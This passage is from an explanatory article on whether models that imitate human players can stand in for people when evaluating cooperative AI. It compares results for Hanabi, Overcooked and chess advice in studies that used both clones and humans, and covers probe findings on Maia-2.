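| Beginners | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Both programs were better partners than the human experts on average, but expert testers did best with other experts. A quarter of the testers called themselves experts. If 56% had done so, with the other groups in the same proportions to one another, the human experts would have matched piKL3 on average. Hu and colleagues write that the choice of testers has a "profound impact" on the numbers. Most of the differences within groups are uncertain because each tester played only one game with each partner, but the advantage experts had with other experts fits what conventions would produce.

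Exploiting the clone may explain only part of the 6.5 points that the best response lost with real people. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the loss too, because experts who played with the best response repeatedly averaged 21.2. In that second experiment piKL3 averaged 22.2, but the difference was not statistically significant over about 110 games with each program.

Scores also leave out how people feel about a partner. Fukushima and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, although the scores were similar. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used questionnaires to study this. In one of its experiments, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two programs. A proxy cannot fill in such a questionnaire, and it can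 predict moves without having any view of its partner.

### The same programs with a clone and with people

Researchers can test a proxy directly by comparing how the same systems perform with the proxy and with people as partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, did this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. They first compared their program, PASD, with three others, using a model that imitates human players as the partner. They then tested PASD and one rival, HiPT, with 19 people.

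| Kitchen | HiPT with clone | PASD with clone | HiPT with people | PASD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 150 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 113 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 106 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 44 | 20 | 35 |

PASD beat HiPT in all five kitchens with both kinds of partner. But scores with the clone often differed greatly from scores with people. They were about half as high in Asymmetric Advantages and at least two thirds too high in Coordination Ring, so the clone would mislead a designer who wanted to know which kitchen suits people best.

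This is also an easy test of the ranking, because PASD's lead was large. With the clone, a program called FCP came second in every kitchen, but it beat HiPT by only 2 points in Coordination Ring. Ahmad and colleagues left FCP out of the human study to keep the sessions short, so the closest comparisons remain untested with people.

### Choosing advice for a learner

A chess engine's best move is often poor advice for a weak player, because it may work only if the player finds several hard moves afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues built an adviser that recommends the move with the highest expected result if both sides then continue like people of the player's rating. They estimated the expected result with a network trained on human games.

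They first tested this method in simulation on 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. They played out 64 games from each position after the recommended move, using the same network for both players. At a rating of 800, the adviser's moves won more than 2 percentage points more often than Stockfish's, and at 2400 about 0.3 points more often.

Here the clone both helps choose the advice and scores it. If it wrongly predicts that 800-rated players will play some kind of attack well, it will recommend that attack and then play it well in the simulation. The simulation can show that the network's predictions of results match its own play, but not that either matches what people do.

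Detecting the average gains with human players would take a very large experiment. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a 2-point difference between two win rates near 50% takes about 10,000 games per method, and detecting a 0.3-point difference takes over 400,000. Narayanan and colleagues therefore chose 100 positions in which the model predicted that its own advice would beat both Stockfish's move and a typical human move by at least 20 points. They recruited 20 players, who finished 600 games from these positions, each starting after the model's advised move, Stockfish's move or a typical human move.

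Below a rating of 2000, the adviser's moves did significantly better than the other two. Their lead over Stockfish's was more than 35 points among the weakest players and zero among the strongest, whereas the model had predicted a lead of about 20 points at every level. So the model ranked the two kinds of advice correctly for weaker players, but it underestimated the benefit for the weakest and overestimated it for the strongest.

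The result at the top may arise because the clone plays too weakly there, as sampled policies have in other studies, and so spoils Stockfish's recommendations more often than a real 2400-rated player does. Choosing the positions with the largest predicted gaps also favours those where the model overestimated the benefit.

The people in the study still played against the clone. Some advice probably works by setting problems for the opponent, and the experiment can't show whether human opponents would have made the same mistakes as the clone. Players also had to accept each recommended move, whereas a real student might reject it or follow it without understanding it. The study measured the result of a single game, so it doesn't show whether players learned anything from the advice. A move that leads to easy positions might even teach a student less than one that leads to harder positions.

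### Building AI that a weaker partner can follow

The same idea applies to programs that share a task with a weaker partner. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, used two forms of team chess in which each side has a strong player and a weak one. In the tag team, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and they cannot consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses a move with it. The Maia network for 1100-rated players played the weak partner on both sides.

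One side's strong player was Leela, and the other's was one of three programs designed for weak partners. The first ran a search using only Maia's predictions. The second looked two half-moves ahead, averaging over who might move next, and picked the move with the best expected result. The third was a version of Leela that Hamade and colleagues trained further on games played in these formats.

All three programs won more than half the points against Leela in both formats. The second scored 66.5% in the tag team, the best result in that format, and the first scored about 60% in hand and brain. When they played Leela alone in ordinary chess, the search program scored 0.5% and the other two scored 14% and 12.5%. Their advantage in teams therefore came from how they affected the weaker players.

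Hamade and colleagues measured each player's errors as the average loss in winning chances per move. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead program played slightly worse than Leela, losing 1.37 percentage points a move to Leela's 1.16. But the Maia on the program's team lost 3.37 points, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The program left its partner easier positions and set traps for the opposing Maia.

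This was an ideal case, since the program had an exact copy of the network it was playing with. Hamade and colleagues then tried partners that differed from the copy:

- Programs designed for the 1900 network also worked with the 1100 network, but the reverse was not always true. They suggest that a program used to weak players makes risky moves to set traps, which backfire when a stronger player avoids them.
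- With 23 networks fine-tuned to individual players rated 1400 to 1900, the look-ahead program used the generic Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23.
- With a version of Stockfish weakened to the same strength as the 1100 network, nothing transferred. Programs designed for Maia lost with the weakened Stockfish as their partner, and the reverse also held.

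The last test matters most for choosing a proxy. A designer who used a weakened engine in place of a person would have ended up with a program suited to that engine, even if the engine had exactly the right strength.

The test with individual players is the closest to real use. Replacing the generic network with the individual ones cut the lead over an even score from 16.5 points to 3.3. Some of that drop may be because these players have higher ratings and are harder to trap. A real partner could also respond to the program's style in ways that neither kind of network does. Hamade and colleagues did not test their programs with people, but they call doing so the natural next step.

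### What a weak player knows

A teacher might want to use a model set to a rating of 1100 as a simulated student, to find out which ideas such students lack. The model would then have to make the same mistakes as novices for the same reasons, so matching their moves would not be enough.

*Playing Dumb* examined what happens inside Maia-2 when its rating setting changes. The paper defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether the opponent is threatening a particular piece. For each concept it trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether the concept is present.

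The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. A probe trained at one setting also worked at the others. When the network plays like a novice and leaves its queen under attack, its internal state still encodes the attack.

The paper then tested whether that information could support better moves. It selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. It froze the network except for the last layer, which turns the internal numbers into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters, and retrained that layer separately for each of 71 concepts. In new positions of the same kind, the share of best moves for the lowest range of ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the training used only the network's internal states at its highest setting.

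This does not mean that the network has a master's skill when set to play like a novice. It already solves these positions at a higher setting, and each retrained layer learned the right answers for one concept. On positions about other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original network in all but the lowest rating range. The concepts also cover only the current position, so the study does not show whether long plans are equally available at every setting.

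Maia-2 can imitate weak players without lacking the knowledge they lack, because of how it is trained. The network has to detect threats to predict a strong player's moves, and detecting them also helps it predict a beginner's, since it can then estimate how often beginners overlook them. The loss does not reward it for failing to detect threats when the rating is low.

A model that imitates a novice's moves is not evidence of what a novice knows. A real 1100-rated player who leaves the queen to be captured may not have seen the attack, or may have seen it and miscalculated, and the right lesson depends on which. The model's moves can help a teacher find positions where such players tend to go wrong, but they do not show why. The model also cannot predict how a student will respond to teaching. A lesson might appear to work quickly on a simulated student because a small change can bring out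 information the network already had, while a person would have to learn it.

A tutor should predict a novice's mistakes while keeping an expert's understanding. Maia-2 does both, which makes it a poor model of a student's mind but could make it useful for teaching.

### When a proxy is enough

A proxy is most useful for deciding what to test with people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) used a clone and other programs that had not taken part in training to choose which Overcooked systems would go on to human trials. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) also added other partners, because its clone was limited by the human data available. Using several kinds of proxy helps most if they have different faults. Off-belief learning came first in the contest but did very badly with the rule-based Hanabi bot, which is a reason to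 test it with people before relying on its ranking.

Human trials need so many games that this filtering is necessary. In the Hanabi experiment with 56 testers, the scores of single games had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. With that much noise, a trial needs about 1,500 games with each of two programs to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between them, unless the same people play with both. A proxy can play that many games in an afternoon.

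A proxy is enough to compare systems if the lead is large, no system was trained with that proxy or a close copy of it, and the proxy was trained on games played by the kind of people who will use the system. A narrow lead needs a human trial, as does any claim about how many points people will gain. Human trials should also include a system that the proxy ranked second or third, because testing the top system only against a clearly weaker one shows little about whether the proxy's ranking is correct.

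Experiments also need people when they measure something that game records do not contain, such as whether a player trusts a partner, learns from advice or wants to play again. For these questions, a model can at most help researchers choose which positions and partners to use in the experiment.
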